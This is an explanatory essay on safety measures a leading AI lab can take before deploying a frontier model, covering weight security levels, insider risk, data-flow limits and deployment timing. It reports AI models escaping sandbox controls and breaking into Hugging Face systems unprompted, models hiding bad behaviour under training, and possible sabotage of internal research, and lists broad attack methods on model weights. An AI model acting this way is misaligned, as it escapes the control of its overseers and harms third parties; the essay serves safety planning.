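# Safety measures a leading AI lab can take before deploying a powerful model

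## Why a lab with a lead might hold a model back

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These models can write software, carry out research and operate computers with little supervision, and the same abilities can cause serious harm. A developer that finishes such a model first has a lead, which is the time before any competitor can deploy a comparable one. It can use that time to sell the model, or it can hold the model back for a while and work to reduce three risks: that someone steals the model, that people use it to do harm, and that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions.

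### From training to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer trains the network on huge quantities of text, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights so that the network predicts text a little better. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training takes a great deal of computing, but the resulting model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run it without the developer.

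OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides what happens next into stages, each with its main precaution. During research, the developer keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted outside connections. During internal deployment, the developer's staff use the model for real work while the developer tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. During external deployment, customers use the model, and the developer has to guard against both misuse and misalignment at scale. Customers usually send requests to the developer's servers rather than receiving the weights, so the developer can still refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model.

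A model can do harm before customers have it, for example if it is stolen. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and can probably retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Clymer's *Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025), a plan for a safety-minded developer, ranks protecting the weights above protecting the developer's secret methods. The weights are easier to guard, because employees can memorize a method but not the weights. Losing the weights is also worse than losing the methods once models can do AI research, because the thief can use the stolen model to invent new methods, and the developer can do very little to stop the thief from scaling it up recklessly.

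Harm can also start inside the lab. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026). That August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

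A less dramatic case from July 2026 may be more useful to a lab planning its precautions. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff a model trained to work on long tasks, then saw kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes the problem partly to persistence, because a model that keeps trying for a long time has more chances to do something unwanted. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. Internal use therefore served as a further test, but it found these failures only by letting them happen.

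OpenAI had already written part of this reasoning into policy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI will not deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

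### Misuse and misalignment

Suppose a criminal gang uses a released model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write a program that locks its patient records. The model has done what its user asked, so this is misuse, which is harm done by people who use a model for dangerous ends. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of misalignment, in which a model pursues ends or takes actions that its developers did not intend. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a model that followed instructions more faithfully would have prevented the harm. Such a model would be more useful to the gang, but one that kept to its developers' limits would have stayed in the sandbox.

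Misuse and misalignment call for different precautions. A developer guards against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening what users send, checking who its customers are, and giving a few of them access before the rest. Most of these measures do little against misalignment, because a misaligned model can cause harm even when an honest customer gives it a harmless task. Guarding against misalignment requires training and tests aimed at the model's own behaviour, a secure sandbox, monitoring of what the model does, and limits on the systems it can access. Protecting the weights helps against both, because barriers that prevent theft can also stop the model from copying itself to outside systems.

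The two sets of precautions can interfere with each other. OpenAI had good reason to reduce safeguards in its hacking tests, since it wanted to learn how much a malicious user might achieve, but this presumably made it rely more on the sandbox.

### The Magma scenario

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), who was then helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered how a company should behave if it sees all this coming and has time to prepare. He imagined a company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that can automate everything people do to advance science and technology. Magma would train this system largely on human feedback. People would judge its work on many kinds of task, and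 training would reinforce what they judged to be good.

Magma also has a lead, which gives it between six months and two years to set up special precautions before there is much chance of anyone else deploying transformative AI. It can use its own models to stay ahead after that.

Karnofsky gives Magma four goals for the period before it has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. The central goal is alignment, which he thinks ordinary commercial effort will not achieve. If a model behaves badly, its developer can try to train the behaviour away, but the training may teach the model to hide the behaviour until humans can no longer stop it. The model would then pass every test that resembles normal use. A company could therefore sell a model at a good profit even though it is not safe enough to trust with real power.

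Magma's next goal is security, both to prevent theft of the model weights and to contain its own models while their alignment is in doubt.

Magma should also look for deals with other companies, from limited agreements to share safety information to a merger. Two companies that both want to go slowly may still race because each fears that the other is less careful. A deal could remove that fear. If rivals hold shares in Magma, for instance, they lose less if Magma wins the race. Karnofsky expects such deals to become easier once it is clear who leads, and warns that they need careful design to stay within antitrust law.

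The remaining goal is to produce public goods, meaning knowledge that lowers the risk from everyone's models. Magma could show under controlled conditions that a model exploits security holes or manipulates its supervisors. It could also report that a model did neither when people had expected it to. A finding that the danger is low is useful too, because careful developers can then move faster.

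Of the four, deals have proved the hardest to get. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described to employees three proposals for slowing AI development jointly, and predicted that the company would soon learn how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree. The next month Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. They argued in part that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they named nobody to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. A rival that Magma does not already trust would have little reason to slow down on those terms.

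### Selective information sharing

Providing public goods conflicts with security. To convince the world that a model is dangerous, Magma has to show what the model can do, but a less careful company that sees the demonstration may decide to build a similar one as fast as possible. Karnofsky proposes selective information sharing, in which Magma chooses the audience for each piece of information based on what it would let people do.

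A lab can give everyone safety techniques that work and general warnings about the risk, because even a careless developer might use them to fix a fault. It should often limit demonstrations of how powerful or dangerous the newest systems are to governments and to developers with a record of caution, and it should not share the weights with anyone.

But much of what Magma knows belongs in more than one of these groups. A method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, and evidence about the size of the danger is also evidence about how far AI has advanced. Magma would have to judge case by case and decide which of its competitors count as cautious, which Karnofsky leaves open. He advises labs to set up internal procedures for deciding what to publish, and legal agreements for sharing with trusted competitors, well before they have anything highly sensitive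 to share, though he expects the first attempts to be clumsy.

### Acting and waiting

Karnofsky compares Magma's position to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the racers. Magma may cause a catastrophe with its own model if it moves too fast, which he calls action risk, or let a less careful company get ahead and cause one if it moves too slowly, which he calls inaction risk. In principle, Magma should deploy when the inaction risk exceeds the action risk.

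That comparison depends on whether releasing early would reduce the danger from a rival's model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that releasing Magma's model today carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, and that six more months of work would cut this to 1%. Suppose also that a rival may release its own model during those six months, which adds a 3% chance. If Magma's early release wouldn't reduce the danger from the rival's model, Magma should wait, because the total risk is about 4% with waiting and 5% without. But if Magma's model would halve that danger, for instance by finding and patching the software flaws that the rival's model would exploit, the total risk with early release is about 3.5%, which is lower than with waiting.

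A careless rival is therefore a weak reason to hurry. Magma also needs reason to believe that its own model would protect people from the rival's, and it has to subtract the harm done if an impressive release makes the rival hurry. A long lead weakens the argument further. If nobody else can deploy anything comparable for a year, almost none of the rival's 3% falls within the next six months, so Magma gives up very little safety by using that time. Anthropic has published a commitment that applies if it leads, though a lead is difficult to measure.

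OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", in words that Constantin quotes. A lab that holds back a finished product also gives up revenue.

A lab may also misjudge these risks in its own favor. Karnofsky points out that a company will find it easy to believe that its systems are safer than everyone else's. *Principles for the AGI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks for overwhelming evidence of net benefit before anyone imposes a significant risk on others, and suggests that benefits perhaps ten times as large as the harms might be enough. In the example above, early release removes 1.5 percentage points of risk and adds 1, a ratio of only 1.5. One commenter objected that requiring a tenfold margin would probably cripple many developers, but granted that the rule might still be right. Ten may well be too strict, but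 guesses about catastrophe can easily be off by a factor of three, so a lab that acts on a ratio of 1.5 is relying mostly on its own optimism.

Clymer disagrees about when a lab should start slowing down for safety. In Clymer's plan, the developer, also called Magma, scales up about as fast as it can until AI makes its software research perhaps three times faster, and puts most of its safety effort into preparation. Slowing down probably becomes worthwhile at some point after that, because earlier models pose little danger of a takeover by AI, or by the people who control it, and a company far behind the leaders has less influence. The Hugging Face break-in does not refute this, because Clymer counts only harms on the scale of a takeover. A lab that also cares about ordinary break-ins has reason to slow down sooner.

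### If the company is not a good actor

Karnofsky's scenario assumes that Magma is trying to get a good outcome for humanity and is competent enough for its actions to match its intentions. He assumes the same of a second imaginary body, an international agency that tracks AI projects and can censure or shut down dangerous ones, and that the two trust each other. He admits this is a rosy picture. Without that trust, Magma might tell the agency less and keep to measures it can carry out alone, and the agency might treat Magma as an adversary.

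The case is harder when a lab deserves the distrust, because it can use nearly every argument in the scenario as an excuse. It can cite a careless rival to justify a rushed release, or selective information sharing to justify hiding an embarrassing test result. Outsiders then need evidence that the lab did not select, and someone needs the power to stop a release over the objections of the people who would profit from it.

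Karnofsky attributed part of this problem to company law, under which shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable product. OpenAI's structure partly remedies this by requiring its directors to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company, calls this concession crucial and adds that a safety committee of the parent nonprofit's board "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision. The group's doubt is fair, because an outsider cannot easily tell from these rules whether the committee would overrule the leadership when a great deal of money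 was at stake.

### The order of work

A lab that waits until its model is finished has already missed the best time to begin several of the precautions. They overlap, and most continue after release, but a lab has to start them in roughly this order:

1. Protect the weights. Clymer argues that security takes longer to prepare than any other way of slowing the spread of dangerous AI, and that the strongest protection needs help from government agencies from early on.
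2. Isolate the training environment and set up monitoring, before the model is capable enough to break out.
3. Test the model and write the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) holds that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.
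4. Limit what the model may do inside the company, before staff begin to rely on it.
5. Bring in outside reviewers while there is still time to act on what they find.
6. Open access in stages, to small groups of users before large ones.
7. Decide before each of those stages how much longer to wait, using a fresh estimate of the lead.

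## Protecting the weights against theft

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model, and the thief can run it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, gives a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than a cent for each thousand words that such a model writes.

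Theft can also end a lab's lead. A rival that steals the weights has a comparable model immediately, and the lab loses much of the time it had set aside for testing and review.

Security work has to start early because spending more money cannot speed all of it up. Secure buildings, specialized hardware and an experienced security organization take years of planning, as Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) stress in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the strongest protection. For example, chip makers need years to develop new security features, so a lab has to request them while the makers are still designing the chip.

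### How an attacker could reach the weights

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from national security agencies, AI companies and the security industry. With their help, it compiled a list of 38 methods, in nine categories, that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods on real systems.

| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
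| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the lab has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a hidden back door in a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding an extra, less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the server run the attacker's code |
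| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planting a small device in an office |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with outside code that the lab uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Only 15 of the 38 methods, those in the first four rows, are ordinary hacking. A lab with flawless software could still lose its model to an engineer who takes a bribe or a visitor who plugs in a doctored USB cable. Such a cable costs about $180 and can give an attacker full remote control of a device. An attack can also start outside the office. The attackers who broke into LastPass, a password storage company, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

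RAND also divided attackers into five classes by their resources, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each method. Eight of the methods are probably feasible for states but not for criminals. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spying, physical access and the abilities of the strongest states, where there is little public evidence. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

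### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined the security level a system needs to stop each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Login with more than a password, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
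| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outbound data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

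A lab needs more independent layers of security to protect its model weights against states, because states hold many zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. Layers are independent if an attacker who defeats one still has to defeat the others. A lab that faces a state has to assume that some of its defences will fail without warning.

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much a state wants the model. Leading agencies can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year, and SL4 should stop most of those. SL5 concerns the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 people working for years, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that their state has built up over decades.

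Even SL5 offers no guarantee against theft. RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND wrote that nobody could yet build such a system, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

### Choosing a level

RAND's scale shows how much security is needed to stop a given attacker, but a lab has to decide which attackers it needs to stop for its particular model. It can start by working out what harm a thief could do with the weights but not without them. It can then identify which attackers could do that harm and choose the security level that should stop the strongest of them.

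Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) follows similar reasoning in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to design new weapons of this kind. It recommends about the same security for models that can fully automate the work of large teams of top AI researchers, or dramatically speed it up.

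That last recommendation looks too low for its stated purpose. Under the policy, a developer should show that theft would not make anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A model that automates AI research seems an obvious target for a state's top-priority operation, which SL4 is not meant to stop. Thiergart and colleagues list a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5. However, Anthropic ties the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible agreement on safety, so the level would rise if those attackers included the most capable states.

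A model is most worth stealing while its lab is ahead, because the lab's servers may be the only place to get a model that capable. Once anyone can download a comparable model, thieves gain little by stealing the lab's. The lab therefore needs its best security during the months when it is deciding whether to release the model.

Securing the weights takes years, so the lab has to choose a security level for the models it expects to have later as well as for the one it has now. RAND generally advises labs to get one level's measures working well before spending heavily on the next. But it advises a lab that has to climb several levels within a few years to begin the slowest parts of the higher levels while it is still working on the lower ones.

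### The main controls

Every copy of the weights needs protection, and research teams tend to make many copies for experiments and backups. A lab should first find them all and move them to a few guarded servers. It also needs rules that stop people from making new copies elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on weights, one of which blocks staff from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's protected area.

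The lab can also reduce the number of people with access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to go. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The disagreement matters less if researchers work through a hardened interface, a program that runs their tasks and returns the results but has no command for copying the weights. Most researchers need to query the model, train it further or measure what happens inside it, and very few need to read the whole file. The program should be small and use as little outside code as possible, so that reviewers can check it thoroughly.

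Some people will still need more direct access, and a lab can require a second person to approve it. Anthropic does this for access to weights. A dishonest engineer, or an outsider who has stolen the engineer's account, then has to persuade or deceive a colleague. The rule works only if the second person checks the request, which is hard to keep doing when nearly all requests are innocent. Anthropic also makes staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon becomes useless.

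An insider-risk programme guards against theft by people who have a legitimate reason to be near the weights. The lab vets them, monitors their access for unusual patterns and gives colleagues a way to report concerns. The programme also has to cover contractors, who may have more access than their work requires. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), include fake model weights as bait. Nobody has an honest reason to open them, so any attempt to do so is an unusually clear warning to the security team. At SL4, RAND adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

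Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before using them, and someone who controls the computer can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing largely prevents this by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the hardware, where even the machine's administrator cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, relied on the computer's main processor for some of the protection, and makers of such chips did not claim to stop an attacker who could physically tamper with them.

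### Limiting the flow of data

The size of a frontier model makes it harder to steal. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each in two bytes. The complete file is then 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes, and the time needed to send it out is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

- at 100 megabytes a second, 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours;
- at 1 megabyte a second, 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

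At the higher speed, a thief could finish overnight, while at the lower speed the security team would have more than three weeks to notice. The limit has to cover all traffic leaving the protected area, or the thief can split the file and send the parts over several connections. It should also be built into the hardware, as RAND calls for at SL4, so that an intruder who takes over the software cannot raise it. Anthropic restricts data transfer at the network level and expects this to make theft slower and easier to detect.

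A thief can also shrink the file by rounding each weight to half a byte. This usually reduces a model's quality somewhat, but it would cut the example to half a terabyte, which takes less than six days to transfer at 1 megabyte a second. A lab should calculate its limit from the smallest version that would be worth stealing.

RAND's experts had a heated argument about limits on outgoing bandwidth. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each view makes sense for some uses of a model. Suppose each user receives text at 40 words a second, or about 240 bytes. A limit of 1 megabyte a second could then serve about 4,000 users at once, which is enough for a lab's own staff. A public service with a million simultaneous users would need about 240 megabytes a second, and a thief who took over that capacity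 could send out 2 terabytes in less than two and a half hours.

So a lab can set a much tighter limit before release than afterwards, which is one practical advantage of holding a model back. It can save more capacity by processing results inside the protected area. For example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only summaries of experiments. They add that the method depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave. If it is not, the lab needs other controls.

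A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, since 2 terabytes fit on a hand-sized drive. High-security sites therefore ban personal devices and search for hidden ones. The limit also does not stop an intruder from altering the weights in place or using the model on the lab's own computers. It offers almost no protection for research ideas, which may fit in a short message.

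Protecting the weights does not stop distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually imperfect, but the copier needs only an ordinary customer's access. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six AI firms based in China of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer can limit how much each account may ask and look for suspicious patterns of questions. Outsiders cannot query a model before its release, so delaying release also delays distillation.

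### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 to make SL5 practical for AI labs. Security engineers from leading labs contributed. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A lab would construct the buildings, hire and vet the staff, and obtain the hardware in advance, but would accept the restrictions on daily work only when a model needed that level of security.

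As of its June 2026 update, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. They add to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. This preliminary version is far from complete because it covers only measures that need years of preparation.

In the proposed design, a lab trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. That network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves, and only computers inside an enclave can reach the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only software that the lab has tested and digitally signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave. If the lab has to move more than that, staff carry it on encrypted disks.

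The rooms have no windows if safety codes permit, and shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off. People enter one at a time between interlocking doors. Anyone without the highest internal clearance needs an escort, and two cleared people must be present at all times. Where the network links two sites, the data passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

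Some of the difficulties have no known solution. Labs increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which exchange large amounts of data during training, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make this infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they suggest a form of reinforcement learning in which staff carry updates between the sites on disks once a day. They also do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Training data also has to come from outside, and an attacker can plant material in it that corrupts the model. Their draft calls for screening all such data, but they acknowledge that present methods fail against a sophisticated attacker.

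### Protecting research insights

A competitor who can't get the weights may try to get the ideas behind them instead. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A competitor who learns two years' worth of such methods could therefore train a comparable model with about an eighth of the computing.

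Insights leak more easily than weights because they are small and exist in many places, including code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. An employee can accidentally reveal one in a conversation at a conference. The study lists 44 methods of attack, and the experts consulted for it rated those that exploit people and poor procedures as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

The main defence is compartmentalization, dividing the work so that each person learns only what their job requires and few people know the whole method. The study defines five levels of protection for insights, parallel to those for weights. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. At the top two levels, a lab might have to move researchers into isolated facilities, restrict their travel and communication,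 and vet them to government standards.

A lab does not need the same level of protection for weights and insights. It could reasonably aim for the fourth level for weights and the second for insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. This choice fits Clymer's ranking of weights above methods. Another reason for it is disruption to work, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to be greater with strong protection of insights than with strong protection of weights, because protecting insights restricts what people may say to each other.

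Compartmentalization can also weaken a lab's internal checks. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to share its complete risk assessments with all staff who hold regular clearance. The policy now requires it to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the rest a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material as reasons. The change is a sensible response to the risk of leaks, but it leaves fewer people who could notice that an assessment is wrong.

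### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic has published more than most companies about which thieves it does and does not try to stop. It calls its stronger set of current safeguards ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, and activated it for relevant models in May 2025. ASL-3 security is meant to protect weights from most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The February 2026 *Risk Report* puts three kinds of attacker out of scope: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

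Anthropic defines the sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 by their access rather than their skill. They are people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to steal a model. ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, because reducing insider risk is one of SL3's central goals.

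Before May 14, 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion in the month it activated ASL-3, and gave a reason for each danger the standard addressed. For chemical and biological weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the total risk. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried that the models would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

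One weakness in the argument about weapons is that a single insider who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards, and the developer cannot fix that as it might fix a jailbreak. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak is the more likely route, but that depends on how its jailbreak defences compare with its control of insiders, and the jailbreak defences have probably improved since. The *Risk Report* also gives a more practical reason for leaving out sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, which is that stopping them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

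For more capable models, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 across the industry but does not promise to reach it regardless of what others do. When it announced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost but might find higher levels impossible to achieve alone, citing RAND's judgement on SL5 as an example. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one careful developer paused to build defences while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It promises instead to pay for ambitious security research, some of which it had started by April 2026.

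The policy makes a stronger promise for the case where Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong argument for safety along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations, which include roughly SL4 security. But the promise lasts only while Anthropic believes its lead is significant. If the missing security took three years to build and the lead lasted one, the promise would lapse before the work was finished. The promise would be much more useful if the parts that take longest to build were already in place when the lead began.

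### Where the labs stand

In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper on how governments could oversee frontier AI, stated that no company was meeting SL3. If that was correct, none could be expected to stop a criminal syndicate or a determined employee. The claim is now more than a year old, and labs have strengthened their defences since. Outsiders can't easily check it because companies, for good reason, keep the details of their security secret.

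Later evidence suggests that the most capable states remain well ahead. Anthropic's own description from February 2026 excludes them. The SL5 Task Force states in an undated page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice does not reach SL5, and that on the present path labs will probably automate AI research before they get there. The task force exists to promote SL5, so it has some interest in describing a large gap, but its view agrees with RAND's. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into parts of its research infrastructure. They started from inside the company, unlike an outside attacker, but the incident shows that even a leading lab had weaknesses that a skilled intruder could exploit.

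Better standards would make such comparisons easier. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, an undated report from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that the most commonly used security standards were not designed for AI training. A lab may therefore pass a respected audit that doesn't check for some of the ways its weights could be stolen. The US government has begun to address this. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July, examines threats to the computers, networks and storage in an AI data centre. It leaves staff, suppliers and the building to a related project, although physical access is the category with the most methods on RAND's list.

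The public record of thefts is a poor guide to how safe the weights are. A leak on the internet becomes known at once, but a state that steals a model for its own use has a strong reason to hide the theft. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, so a lab could already have lost a model without knowing it.

### What security costs

Up to about SL3, much of the work is good practice that large technology companies follow anyway, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a lab can afford it. Cost and effort then rise steeply. At SL4, the lab has to cut its systems down until specialists can check every remaining security-critical part, often by hand, and it gives up much more speed and convenience to do so. SL5 may require new data centres, and the lab may have to leave an important service broken rather than connect an outside device to repair it.

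Researchers bear much of this burden. In a weight enclave they cannot write a few lines of code, run them on the model and change them a minute later, because every program must be tested and signed before it runs. This would also slow a lab that used its lead to understand its model better. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, work directly with its weights, and the SL5 standard would move their work into the enclave. The standard does let researchers experiment more freely with less sensitive models outside the enclave, which helps if what they learn also holds for the model inside.

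Besides delays, staff may face close monitoring, interviews with people who know them and limits on what they can do after they leave. Some will prefer to work for a less strict competitor. RAND's experts disagreed most about the benefits and downsides of the SL4 and SL5 measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture.

Stronger security can slow a lab's work, and the lab can compare that delay with the time it stands to lose from a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab has a lead of 12 months and that a theft would end the lead at once. Without stronger security the chance of theft is 30%, so the lab keeps 8.4 months of its lead on average. Stronger security uses up 2 months but cuts the chance of theft to 10%, which leaves an average of 9 months. The lab therefore keeps slightly more of its lead with stronger security, even before it counts the harm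 a thief could do. If the same measures cut the chance only to 20%, the average would be 8 months, and the lab would have to justify the delay by the harm the measures prevent.

The calculation also shows why a lab should prefer measures it can prepare before it has the model. A secure building that is ready in time costs money but uses up little of the lab's lead. Controls that staff have practised with on earlier models will also slow them less.

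### Whether a company can withstand a state

At the extremes, some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND took a middle position, concluding that off-the-shelf products and standard practice cannot protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, but that a lab could plausibly defend against such a state with isolation and new hardware.

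Past breaches give good reason to doubt that a lab could protect its weights from a state. Attackers have breached US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. A state can also combine methods, for example by recruiting an employee to carry in a device that exploits a flaw nobody else knows about. A lab has even less chance against its own government if that government is willing to use its power at home. RAND includes "military takeover" in its list of ways to gain physical access.

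These cases may overstate the danger to weights, because weights are large and therefore harder to get out. A spy who wants documents has to get out only a few megabytes, and a saboteur may not need to get anything out. A thief who wants a frontier model has to remove terabytes, or at least hundreds of gigabytes, and the lab can tightly limit how much data leaves. An isolated network, a hardware limit on outbound data and strict searches at the door would force even a very capable state to spend longer and take more risks.

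That added difficulty is valuable for a lab with a lead of a year or so, because it needs to keep the weights from rivals only until it has made the model and the world around it safer. But no company has shown that it can hold off a top-priority operation for that long. A lab planning how to use its lead should assume that a theft it never detects might end that lead early.

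## Isolating and monitoring the model inside the lab

Most defences against theft are designed to keep outsiders out, but a model in training already runs on the lab's own computers, where it can write programs and send commands. The lab therefore needs to contain the model as well as protect its weights. It also needs to be able to see what the model is doing and stop it quickly.

### Why training and testing need their own precautions

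Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test its behaviour and add filters before releasing it to customers. A model still in development may not have completed its safety training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

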